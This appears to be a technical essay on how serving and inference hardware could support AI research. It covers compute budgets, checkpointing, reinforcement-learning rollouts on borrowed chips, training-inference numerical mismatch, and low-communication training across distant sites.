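More recent flagship models have used more compute, though less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, because the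 claim covers only "most" of the models.

Anthropic's wording also doesn't show how far below 10²⁶ the others were. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company's Sam McCandlish says he expects a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ to cover more Claude models than the old one of 10²⁶, which suggests that some fall in between. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take about a month on 10,000 chips and about eight months on the 1,152 chips in sixteen racks. Sixteen racks are therefore still too few to train a flagship model on a normal schedule, but the shortfall is much smaller than the seven years in the table suggest.

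### How large research experiments are

Companies publish little about the size of their experiments. Roughly 90 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 research compute spending went to work other than final training runs, and small experiments were only part of that work. Denain and Wu say it included synthetic data, experiments at various scales and unreleased models. Epoch AI also includes "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run.

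Experiments' share of spending also overstates their share of the arithmetic. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If research other than final runs got half as much arithmetic per dollar, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of OpenAI's research arithmetic, compared with 9.6 per cent of its spending.

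Anthropic has published a breakdown of research compute by purpose for one week in July 2026. Research and development driven by AI took about 12 per cent and safety work about 6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures can't be used to work out how many chips a typical experiment uses.

Four published experiments give a better idea of the range. The table shows how much arithmetic each involved, estimated with the same formula, and how long each would take at the speed assumed earlier.

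| Experiment | Operations | Time on linked chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt at a *TasteVal* task | Up to 5.8 × 10¹⁹ | 40 hours on 1 |
| NVIDIA's 4-bit test with 8 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10²² | 19 days on 72 |
| DeepSeek's 8-bit test with about 230 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3 days on 1,152 |
| NVIDIA's 4-bit test with 12 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | 18 days on 1,152 |

The largest of these experiments took about 12,000 times as much arithmetic as the smallest. A single *TasteVal* budget could cover training a model with about 700 million parameters from scratch. DeepSeek's test trained a model that used 21 billion parameters per token on about a trillion tokens, which would take almost two months on one rack of 72 chips. Companies usually need a second run of similar size for comparison.

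Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling compute alone makes progress about 37 per cent faster, and doubling both compute and labour makes it twice as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but a company that turned serving chips over to experiments would probably gain most if it also added research agents to design those experiments.

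### Whether small experiments are enough

Researchers hope to use small models to predict what large ones will do. Their main tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of small models and extended to larger ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. For a flagship model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a thousandth of the compute is 10²³ operations, which 1,152 chips could perform in two and a half days.

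Much smaller models can also be informative if researchers tune them carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. The result depended mainly on how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) they tried at each size. With 4 combinations they found no scaling law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. A law was clearly visible with 64, but it became accurate only with 256.

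Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Sixteen random tries would therefore have a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one good combination for the smaller model and more than 99 per cent for the larger. If a researcher tries only a few settings for each method, one method may look better only because its settings happened to be better chosen.

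This kind of search suits serving hardware very well because a 4-million-parameter model trains in less than an hour on one GPU and the runs don't need to exchange data. A rack of 72 chips could finish 256 runs in under four hours, even with no working links between the chips.

Lourie and colleagues applied their method to the question of where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, which had taken the field years to settle. Their small experiments gave the accepted answer, that normalizing before each block works better as models grow. Because they already knew that answer, the result is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about an open question would be. They warn that small errors build up when researchers extend a scaling law far beyond the models they measured, and that research on training data probably needs different methods.

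In experiments that compare training datasets, changing only the learning rate can reverse the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset gave the better model at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. Across 23 data recipes, rankings from small models trained at a standard learning rate often differed from those from carefully tuned models of a billion parameters.

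To fix this, they trained the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower, and the rank correlation with the billion-parameter models rose above 0.95. With very small updates, the ranking depends mostly on whether the training data pushes the weights in a direction that also reduces the validation loss. With larger updates, the curvature of the loss also matters and can favour a different dataset. Training this way makes the small models worse, but their results give a more accurate ranking of the datasets. The correlation may be lower for a flagship model, since a billion parameters is still small.

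Benchmark scores are less predictable than loss. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until they have used a large amount of training compute. For example, if a task has ten steps that all have to be right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task 0.1 per cent of the time. If a new method raises accuracy to 60 per cent per step, the model still completes only 0.6 per cent of tasks, and a 100-task test would probably not show the improvement. At 90 per cent per step, the model completes 35 per cent of tasks.

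Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring loss instead. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models pre-trained on the same data have the same capabilities if their loss is the same. Loss is therefore a reasonable measure for testing architectures and optimizers. It is less useful for comparing datasets, and Kaplan notes that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

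Some problems also appear only in long runs or large models. The 4-bit training run that diverged after more than 300 billion tokens would have looked fine in a short test. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* argues that small experiments alone can't establish that their results will hold at scale, and that someone has to check the prediction with a larger run.

DeepSeek worked in roughly this way. Zhao and colleagues describe testing each technique extensively on small models, tuning it briefly at large scale and then combining everything in one full run. That run had no irrecoverable jumps in loss, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier version of the model. One success doesn't show how often the approach fails, but it suggests that small experiments are a good way to reject most ideas with little compute. A company limited to racks of 72 chips could do most of this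 screening. It would have trouble checking the ideas that passed, because a run of 10²³ operations would take one rack 40 days.

### Storage, checkpoints and failures

If a machine fails during serving, the operator's software sends its requests to other machines, and a replacement only has to load the same unchanging weights. In an ordinary training run, every step needs gradients from every chip, so one failure stops all of them. The run also loses its progress since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer values.

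A checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter, since the gradients and the 16-bit weights don't need saving. That comes to 84 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model and 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek gave every server a separate 400-gigabit link to its storage system, which kept storage traffic off the training network. A serving cluster may have much less write capacity, because it mostly reads weights. If its storage could accept only 5 GB a second in total, saving the 840 GB checkpoint would take 2.8 minutes.

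If interruptions occurred on average once in every 50,000 chip-hours, the billion-parameter run in the earlier table would have a 0.2 per cent chance of being interrupted, and the 7-billion-parameter run about 8 per cent. For these two runs, the researcher could almost do without checkpoints and simply start again after an interruption. The 70-billion-parameter run would have eight interruptions on average, about one every 43 hours, and a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips would have one every half hour.

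Saving often wastes time on writing, while saving rarely loses more work at each failure. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

**time between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save × time between interruptions)**

For the 70-billion-parameter run, this gives a checkpoint every two hours. Writing checkpoints and repeating lost work would take about 5 per cent of the time, plus restart time. Storage ten times as fast would reduce the loss to about 1.5 per cent. The operator can also copy the checkpoint into the host computers' memory, which takes seconds, and let training continue while the hosts write it to storage. Slow storage therefore delays experiments of this size only slightly.

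Reading the training data is even easier. At 4 bytes per token, 1.4 trillion tokens take up 5.6 TB, so the whole group of 1,152 chips would read only about 4 MB a second over 15 days. Training on video or images would require a far higher rate.

Faults that don't stop a chip can be harder to deal with. A slow chip in a serving cluster delays some customers' answers, but in a training run it makes all the other chips wait at every step. Occasional miscalculations may spoil a few answers during serving, but during training they can corrupt the averaged gradients and so every copy of the model. An operator who borrows serving chips for a long run would do well to test them first and leave out the slow or faulty ones.

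## Reinforcement learning, where serving and training meet

A pre-training experiment needs chips that can train throughout, but reinforcement learning needs them only part of the time because generating rollouts is inference. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, calls reinforcement learning "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function" in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. His description covers everything except updating the weights, which requires chips that can train.

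### One cycle

Suppose a company is training a model to solve maths problems and uses 64 problems per cycle, with eight attempts at each.

1. A controller on an ordinary host computer sends the 64 prompts to the inference engines, the programs that run the model on the accelerators.
2. The engines generate 512 rollouts and record the probability the model gave each token.
3. A grader scores every rollout. It may be a program that checks the answer or runs tests in a sandbox, or it may be another model.
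4. A trainer uses the rollouts and their scores to update the weights.
5. The new weights go back to the inference engines, and the next cycle begins.

Only the weight update needs chips that can train. If a model grades the outputs, that is inference too. Sending the new weights back to the inference chips depends mostly on the network. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 95 per cent of weights don't change from one cycle to the next, so a system can send just the changes, even to a distant site.

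A widely used method called GRPO turns scores into instructions for the trainer by comparing attempts at the same problem:

**advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation**

If two of the eight attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the right ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The trainer makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the computation is wasted. Many systems therefore keep generating until they have enough groups with mixed results. In one run, Gao and colleagues saw a cycle produce 5.7 times as many rollouts as the user had asked for.

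### How much of the time goes on rollouts

Rollouts usually take more than half the time, but the share varies a lot. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements of about 70 per cent, 85 per cent and over 90 per cent. In their own tests, they measured 49 per cent for fairly short answers and 58 per cent for longer reasoning. Yang, Li and Wen (2026), in *CTRL*, found shares between 32 and 71 per cent across eight combinations of hardware, model and task.

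Sequence length explains much of the variation. *Libra* (2026) reports that when sequences grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, rollout time rose from 30 to 2,850 seconds, while training time rose only from 135 to 527 seconds. Rollouts' share of the combined time therefore rose from 18 to 84 per cent. Agents have long sequences, and in *PEARL* (2026) rollouts for a software engineering task took 81.8 per cent of the time even with four times as many GPUs as training. If training filled the rest of the time, rollouts used about 95 per cent of the GPU-hours.

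These are shares of time. Rollouts account for only about a quarter of the arithmetic, because generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. Rollouts take so long because the chip spends most of decode waiting for data from memory. Yang and colleagues found that an H100's matrix units were active 10 per cent of the time during rollouts and 56 per cent during training.

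### Separate chips for generating and training

In the separated design, one group of chips generates rollouts while another trains. Hardware prices are a good reason to do this. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) generated rollouts on a mix of H800s and two cheaper accelerators. Per dollar, the cheaper chips offer 1.7 and 2.2 times as much memory bandwidth as the H800 but slightly less 16-bit arithmetic, going by the hourly costs and specifications the paper lists. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) similarly generates rollouts on H20s, which have plenty of bandwidth but little arithmetic, and trains on H800s.

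If the engines waited for new weights after every batch and the trainer waited for new rollouts, one group of chips would always be idle. Most separated systems therefore let the engines keep generating with old weights while the trainer works. A rollout that began with version 10 of the model may reach the trainer when the model is at version 13, a lag of three. Long rollouts lag the most. Some systems load new weights in the middle of a rollout, so different parts of it may come from different versions.

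Stale rollouts show what an older model would do, and the trainer has to allow for that. The usual correction gives each token a weight:

**token's weight = probability under the current model ÷ probability when generated**

If a token had a 10 per cent chance when the engine generated it and has a 15 per cent chance now, the current model would produce it 1.5 times as often, so the trainer gives it a weight of 1.5. A token that went from 1 per cent to 8 per cent would get a weight of 8. To stop a few such tokens from dominating the update, trainers cap the weight, often at around 2, which introduces some bias. Many systems also limit the lag by making the engines wait if they fall too far behind.

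*ROSE* is the most direct test of this design on a serving cluster. Gao and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba trained models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on 16 and 48 dedicated H800s, respectively. They generated some of the rollouts on up to 16 and 64 additional H800s that were simultaneously serving a replayed stream of customer requests. Training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems using only the dedicated GPUs, and the customer requests still met their latency targets. Much of the gain came from having more GPUs, but the result shows that borrowed serving GPUs can speed up a training run even if they only generate rollouts.

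### The same chips in turn

In the shared design, every chip alternates between generating and training. All the rollouts can then come from the current weights, which researchers call on-policy training, so there is no need to correct for staleness. But training can't start until the slowest rollout finishes. In one test on eight H200s, 99 per cent of the rollouts finished within 36 seconds, but the slowest took 157 seconds.

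Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, use the waiting time for training. They noticed that on-policy training can start while some rollouts are still being generated, as long as the weights stay the same until all of them finish. As soon as a GPU runs out of rollouts to generate, TIDE can switch it to training on the completed ones. It accumulates gradients, and the optimizer updates the weights only after the last rollout has been processed.

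Switching GPUs to training mid-cycle is difficult because training needs more memory than inference and usually a different parallel layout. On the H200 server, each GPU could run its own copy of the model for inference, but training split the model across pairs of GPUs. TIDE keeps the training state in the host computer's memory until a GPU needs it. On the servers with less memory, the optimizer stays in host memory permanently.

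The other obstacle is that training needs enough GPUs to be free at once. With the paired layout, a single free GPU can't start training. If the layout instead slices the training state across all the training GPUs, training can't begin until the free GPUs have enough combined memory, and the state must be divided again each time another GPU joins. TIDE therefore moves unfinished rollouts from lightly loaded GPUs to others, but only when that would free a usable group. This also speeds up decode, because the remaining rollouts share larger batches.

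The best time to move rollouts depends on the task and the hardware. TIDE starts cautiously and moves rollouts slightly earlier with each cycle until the training GPUs run out of work, then moves them slightly later. It cancels a move if the receiving GPU has no room for the extra KV caches.

Jacob and colleagues tested TIDE on writing database queries with a 7-billion-parameter model and on maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. The best possible throughput in the table is their estimate for the GPUs with no idle time and full decode batches.

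| Task | GPUs | Idle time without TIDE | Speed-up | Share of best possible throughput, without and with TIDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database queries | 8 H200 | 30.0% | 1.36× | 56.6%, 77.2% |
| Database queries | 4 L40S | 18.5% | 1.21× | 78.4%, 95.1% |
| Maths | 8 H200 | 15.2% | 1.16× | 75.1%, 87.0% |
| Maths | 4 H100 | 12.7% | 1.17× | 83.2%, 97.4% |

The speed-ups are relative to a system in which all the GPUs switch together. TIDE also beat two other on-policy methods, RollPacker and TLT. RollPacker switches half the GPUs to training at one moment in each cycle, which is often too many or too few. TLT uses a small draft model to speed up the slowest attempts, but its overheads made it slower than its own baseline in every test.

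In one cycle of the maths task on H200s, TIDE moved rollouts three times, starting after about four minutes, and finished in 595 seconds instead of 746. The share of GPU time spent idle fell from 20.8 to 3.2 per cent. All the tests used single servers and small models, so they don't show how well the method works across a large cluster. The L40S result is encouraging for borrowed serving hardware, because those GPUs trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only 48 GB of memory each and no fast links between them.

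Even without TIDE, loading and unloading the two programs took at most 3.6 per cent of GPU time. GPUs can evidently switch between inference and training every few minutes if the software for both is ready and the host has enough memory.

*CTRL* goes further and runs both jobs on each GPU at the same time. Yang and colleagues keep the optimizer values in host memory, where the host's CPU updates the weights, and stream the model through the GPU a few layers at a time. For a 14-billion-parameter model on four H100s, training took 5.4 GiB of each GPU's memory, leaving 44.7 GiB for KV caches. Ordinarily, each GPU's slice of the training state would have taken 55 GiB. Running both jobs together was 1.10 to 1.26 times as fast as alternating them.

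### One copy of the weights

In most shared systems, the inference engine and the trainer each have their own copy of the weights, and the trainer's copy has to be converted and transferred after every update. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Beowulf that avoids this by using a single program and one copy of the weights for both jobs. Each GPU switches between two states.

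While a GPU is generating, its memory holds the weights and KV caches, and the optimizer state stays in the host's memory. To switch to training, Beowulf copies the caches of unfinished rollouts to the host and frees their GPU memory. The GPU then runs the forward and backward passes. Beowulf moves the optimizer state onto the GPU only for the update, after the backward pass has finished with its activations, so the GPU never has to hold both at once. When the GPU switches back to generating, the new weights are already in place, and unfinished rollouts continue from their saved caches.

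Zarov and colleagues used this system to train a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. At 12 bytes per parameter, its master weights and optimizer values take up about 1.4 TB, which is a lot of host memory, but TIDE's test servers had between 1.5 and 2 TB each. Over 200 updates, the model's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. This result shows that the method works on a fairly large model, but not that it is faster than using two programs.

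Generation stops whenever the GPUs are training. This delays agents less than it would delay chatbots, because agents' tool calls keep running on other machines. Beowulf isn't strictly on-policy, because some rollouts last for hours and the trainer updates the weights before they finish. The run had no limit on how stale these rollouts could become.

### When the two engines disagree

Even with identical weights, an inference engine and a trainer can give the same token different probabilities. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and then 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that engines generate tokens one after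 another while trainers process a whole sequence in parallel, so they may add the same numbers in different orders. The gap is wider if they also use different code or number formats.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested how much harm this mismatch does by building VeXact, an engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with a standard engine reached an average reward of 0.574, but after 280 steps the reward began falling, eventually to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward kept rising, to 0.753. Everything else was the same, so the numerical differences must have caused the collapse.

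The average difference per token was tiny, but a few tokens differed by a factor of almost three. Training may also reinforce changes that look like improvements because of the trainer's rounding errors but don't carry over to the engine that generates the text.

Some remedies reduce the mismatch at its source. VeXact uses kernels that always add numbers in the same order, which makes them somewhat slower. Other systems calculate the final probabilities in 32 bits, or train in a 16-bit format with finer rounding. In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert. Beowulf records the experts chosen during each rollout and makes the trainer use the same ones.

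Other remedies leave the mismatch in place and correct the update. The weight used for stale tokens also works here, as the trainer's probability divided by the engine's, and *QaRL* (2026) applies it to rollouts from quantized models. A trainer can also discard whole rollouts on which the two disagree too much. Combining this with capped weights brought the standard engine close to VeXact's results. Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering. The pushes that training gives to all the possible next tokens cancel out on average if the engine and trainer agree, but a disagreement leaves a small push unrelated to which token was better. Score centering subtracts that push.

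The right correction depends on what causes the mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 600-million-parameter model on number puzzles for 40 steps. In one test the engine used current weights in 8 bits, and in the other it used 16-bit weights that were never updated. The table shows the final accuracy in each test. The model started at 8.2 per cent and reached 46.5 per cent when trained without either problem.

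| Correction | 8-bit engine | Stale engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Rounding errors stayed about the same size throughout, so a correction could remove nearly all of their effect. Staleness grew worse because each update moved the trainer's weights further from the engine's, which made the next update less accurate. No correction fully made up for 40 missed updates, so the practical solution is to send new weights sooner.

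These results are fairly good news for quantized serving clusters, at least if the trainer corrects for the 8-bit rounding. Mixing chips from different makers could be harder. If OpenAI generated rollouts on Jalapeño and trained on Nvidia GPUs, it couldn't use the same kernels for both and would have to rely more on corrections. Problems can also take hundreds of steps to appear. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports no numerical collapse in a live software engineering run, but the reported results cover only steps 5 to 15.

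### What inference chips gain

The gain from using inference chips depends on how many chips the company has that can train. Suppose its training GPUs currently generate the rollouts and compute the updates. If inference chips that generate just as fast take over the rollouts, the training GPUs only have to compute the updates. The table shows how many inference chips each training GPU can use before the inference chips have to wait for it, and how much faster the research could go.

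| Rollouts' share of GPU time | Inference chips per training GPU | Maximum speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 2× |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3.3× |
| 85% | 5.7 | 6.7× |
| 95% | 19 | 20× |

Real gains would be smaller because extra chips let the system generate more rollouts at once but don't speed up an attempt that is already running alone. *Libra* found that the longest tenth of attempts took more than half the rollout time. Starting the next batch early would use the idle chips but increase staleness.

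Even so, inference chips are probably more useful to researchers for reinforcement learning than for any other kind of training. A chip that can't run a backward pass is useless for a pre-training experiment, but it could do most of the computation in a reinforcement learning run for agents. Jalapeño and Groq's chips could both generate rollouts. Taalas' HC1, which has fixed weights, could do so only if the trainer updated just a small adapter.

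Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes TPU 8i, Google's serving chip, which isn't on sale yet, as "Optimized for inference and reinforcement learning" and TPU 8t as optimized for training. The 8i can probably train as well, so a company could use it in either design, generating rollouts for a group of 8t chips or alternating between generation and training. A company that serves its models on GPUs or TPUs like these could run the whole cycle on its serving fleet. A company that serves on inference-only chips would have to keep enough training GPUs free to train on the rollouts.

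## Scattered sites: distance, networks and power

The chips that generate rollouts and the GPUs that train on them can be in different cities. Serving capacity is often spread over many sites, because each copy of a model answers its own requests without exchanging data with the other copies.

Being close to users is one reason to spread serving hardware across many sites, though probably not the main one for language models. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a request to a data centre 4,000 km away takes about 40 milliseconds to travel there and back. Someone who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice that delay.

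Electricity matters more. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building a second large AI site so far from the first. Serving sites can also be small, which makes power easier to find. Knight reports a claim by Positron's head of sales that an operator with land and power can have a modular inference site running in 90 to 120 days.

### What has to travel

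Research workloads differ greatly in how much data they send between sites. The table uses a 671 GB copy of DeepSeek-V3 for agents and rollouts and a 7-billion-parameter model for training. A 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 GB a second.

| Work | What crosses between sites | How often | 100-gigabit link | 10-gigabit link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent agents | 671 GB of weights | Once | 54 seconds | 9 minutes |
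| Separate experiments | 560 GB of training data | Once | 45 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| Rollouts, all weights sent | 671 GB | Every cycle | 54 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Rollouts, only changes sent | About 7 GB | Every cycle | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| One training run across sites | Up to 28 GB of gradients | Every step | 2.2 seconds | 22 seconds |

Distance affects agents least. Once a site has the model, each agent exchanges only text and files with the outside world. If its sandbox is 4,000 km away, every tool call takes 40 milliseconds longer, which is little compared with the typical pause of almost four seconds between model calls. An agent can also move to another site mid-task. Sending its 14 GB KV cache over a 100-gigabit link would take about a second, while recomputing the cache would take at least 16 seconds.

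Separate experiments are nearly as easy to spread across sites, provided each site has chips and internal links that can handle training. The researcher sends the data, waits hours or days, and collects the results. Rollouts need new weights repeatedly, but the engines can keep generating with the old ones until the new ones arrive.

The hard case is a single training run spread across sites. Inside a data centre, where each chip has its own 400-gigabit link, exchanging the 7-billion-parameter model's gradients takes about half a second. Between sites, all the chips at a site share one connection. Even if each site first adds up its own chips' gradients, a site in a large ring must still send nearly 28 GB per step. If each site had one rack of 72 chips that needed 5.8 seconds of arithmetic per step, the chips would spend almost 80 per cent of their time waiting on a 10-gigabit link.

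Most of that delay comes from limited bandwidth, so a faster link would fix it. Tensor parallelism would be slowed by travel time, which no link can eliminate. Each training step would need 128 exchanges one after another, and at 20 milliseconds each over 4,000 km, travel alone would take 2.6 seconds.

### Training with fewer exchanges

A company with ten small sites and ten experiments should usually run one experiment at each. Training across sites becomes useful when a run is too large for any single site, such as a large-scale check of an idea that worked in small models.

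The best-known way to do this over slow links is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), developed at Google DeepMind. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) sets out the original algorithm, which repeats these steps:

1. Every site starts from the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, without contacting the others.
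3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second, outer optimizer uses the average to update the starting weights, and all the sites continue from the result.

The average in step 4 takes the place of a gradient:

**outer gradient = average over sites of (starting weight − weight after local steps)**

Suppose a weight starts at 0.500 and ends at 0.510 at one site and 0.504 at the other. The differences, start minus end, are −0.010 and −0.004, so the outer gradient is their average, −0.007. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.507. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, so a weight that has moved in the same direction for several rounds moves further. This produces much better models than plain averaging.

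If the sites in the earlier example exchanged data every 100 steps, they would compute for 580 seconds and then communicate for 22, so communication would take less than 4 per cent of the time. The link would still be idle for most of each round and then overloaded. Streaming DiLoCo spreads out the traffic by splitting the model into fragments, sending them at different steps and letting training continue during the transfers.

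Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes that wait by having sites send their fragments to a central program that combines whatever has arrived. The program runs on ordinary processors and gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. A site that fails or falls behind can rejoin later.

#### How large the runs are, and what they lose

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with only 2 to 5 gigabits a second of bandwidth between them. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronised training over such links. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a similar framework for models with more than 100 billion parameters, and describes its test model as the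 largest trained on decentralised clusters at the time.

Measured quality losses are small but not always zero. The perplexities in the table are for a small language model and come from *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025). Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The benchmark scores, where higher is better, come from Google's Decoupled DiLoCo paper.

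| Test | Ordinary data parallelism | DiLoCo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity, 2 workers, exchange every 128 steps | 34.13 | 35.35 |
| Perplexity, 2 workers, exchange every 512 steps | 34.13 | 36.37 |
| Perplexity, 4 workers, exchange every 128 steps | 34.12 | 33.33 |
| Perplexity, 4 workers, exchange every 512 steps | 34.12 | 35.99 |
| Text benchmarks, 5 billion parameters | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Text benchmarks, mixture of experts with 2.8 billion active parameters | 68.4 | 67.9 |

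The first perplexity gap means the loss was about 1 per cent higher. Some of these differences are probably noise, since DiLoCo did better than data parallelism in the third row, but exchanging every 512 steps was worse than exchanging every 128 in both cases.

The penalty seems to shrink as models grow. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) summarises their results as showing that DiLoCo works better at larger sizes and sometimes beats data parallelism. Google's direct comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, so applying this trend to models close to flagship size is an extrapolation.

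*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out another gap in the evidence: most studies compared losses and paid little attention to how models perform after fine-tuning. Google's later paper reports that its method doesn't hinder post-training. Researchers comparing optimizers should still be careful, because under DiLoCo they are testing each one together with the outer optimizer.

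#### Borrowing sites at night

One of Google's experiments resembles a serving fleet with spare capacity at night. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips, while more groups joined and left in a simulated day-night cycle. Half of the run's computation took place while the extra chips were available. The table shows training time relative to a run without the extra chips.

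| Extra chips while available | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 300% | 0.80 | 0.62 |

With data parallelism, borrowing a few distant chips slowed training because of the time spent copying the model to them and exchanging gradients. Decoupled DiLoCo trained faster with the borrowed chips every time, and benchmark scores hardly changed. Its training times are simply the work divided by the number of chips, assuming chips join and leave without delay, so a real fleet would probably do slightly worse.

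The sites don't need identical chips either. Google combined two types of TPU whose speeds differed by 18 per cent, and added another 10 per cent of random variation. When the central program waited for every group, the chips spent 84 per cent of their time on useful work and the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks. When it waited for only one group, useful time rose to 100 per cent but the score fell to 51.4. Adding a short grace period for late groups kept useful time at 100 per cent and raised the score to 55.3.

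DiLoCo doesn't reduce the memory each site needs, because every site trains a full copy of the model. A server with eight 288 GB chips has room for the training state of a 70-billion-parameter model, but a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs at least 38 such chips at every site. The smallest serving sites could therefore join runs only for fairly small models.

### Rollouts from several continents

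Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, and companies already do this in production. An early example is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Prime Intellect, which builds decentralised training systems. Prime Intellect says that scattered machines generated rollouts, validators checked their work, and separate machines trained on the results. According to the *INTELLECT 2 Technical Report*, the rollout machines made up most of the computing power and could be consumer GPUs.

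Sending the weights was slow. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) notes that each 62 GB update took 14 minutes on average, or about 0.6 gigabits a second. Generation and training continued during the transfer, so the chips did not sit idle, but the rollouts were staler.

Newer systems send only the weights that have changed, usually about 1 per cent of the total. Miahi and Belilovsky explain that so few change because rounding hides small updates in the engine's 16-bit copy, as it does in a 4-bit one. In BF16, a weight's copy changes only when the master weight has moved by roughly 1/256 of its size, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical reinforcement learning update is around 0.000003, so it takes about 26 updates in the same direction to change the copy.

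For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduces an update from 14 GB to 140 MB. The engine ends up with exactly the same weights as if it had received the full copy. With 50 seconds of computation between updates, a link of about 0.2 gigabits a second, instead of 20, is enough to keep the GPUs busy 90 per cent of the time. The saving depends on the small learning rates common in reinforcement learning, because larger ones would change more weights at each step.

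Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has used this approach with a much larger model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, using GPUs in three regions. After every training step, the trainer compared the new weights with the old ones and uploaded the differences to ordinary cloud storage. These came to "a handful of gigabytes". Clusters in the US and Europe, run by the inference company Fireworks AI, downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights. They needed no direct connection to the training cluster, and training continued when rollout services had complete outages.

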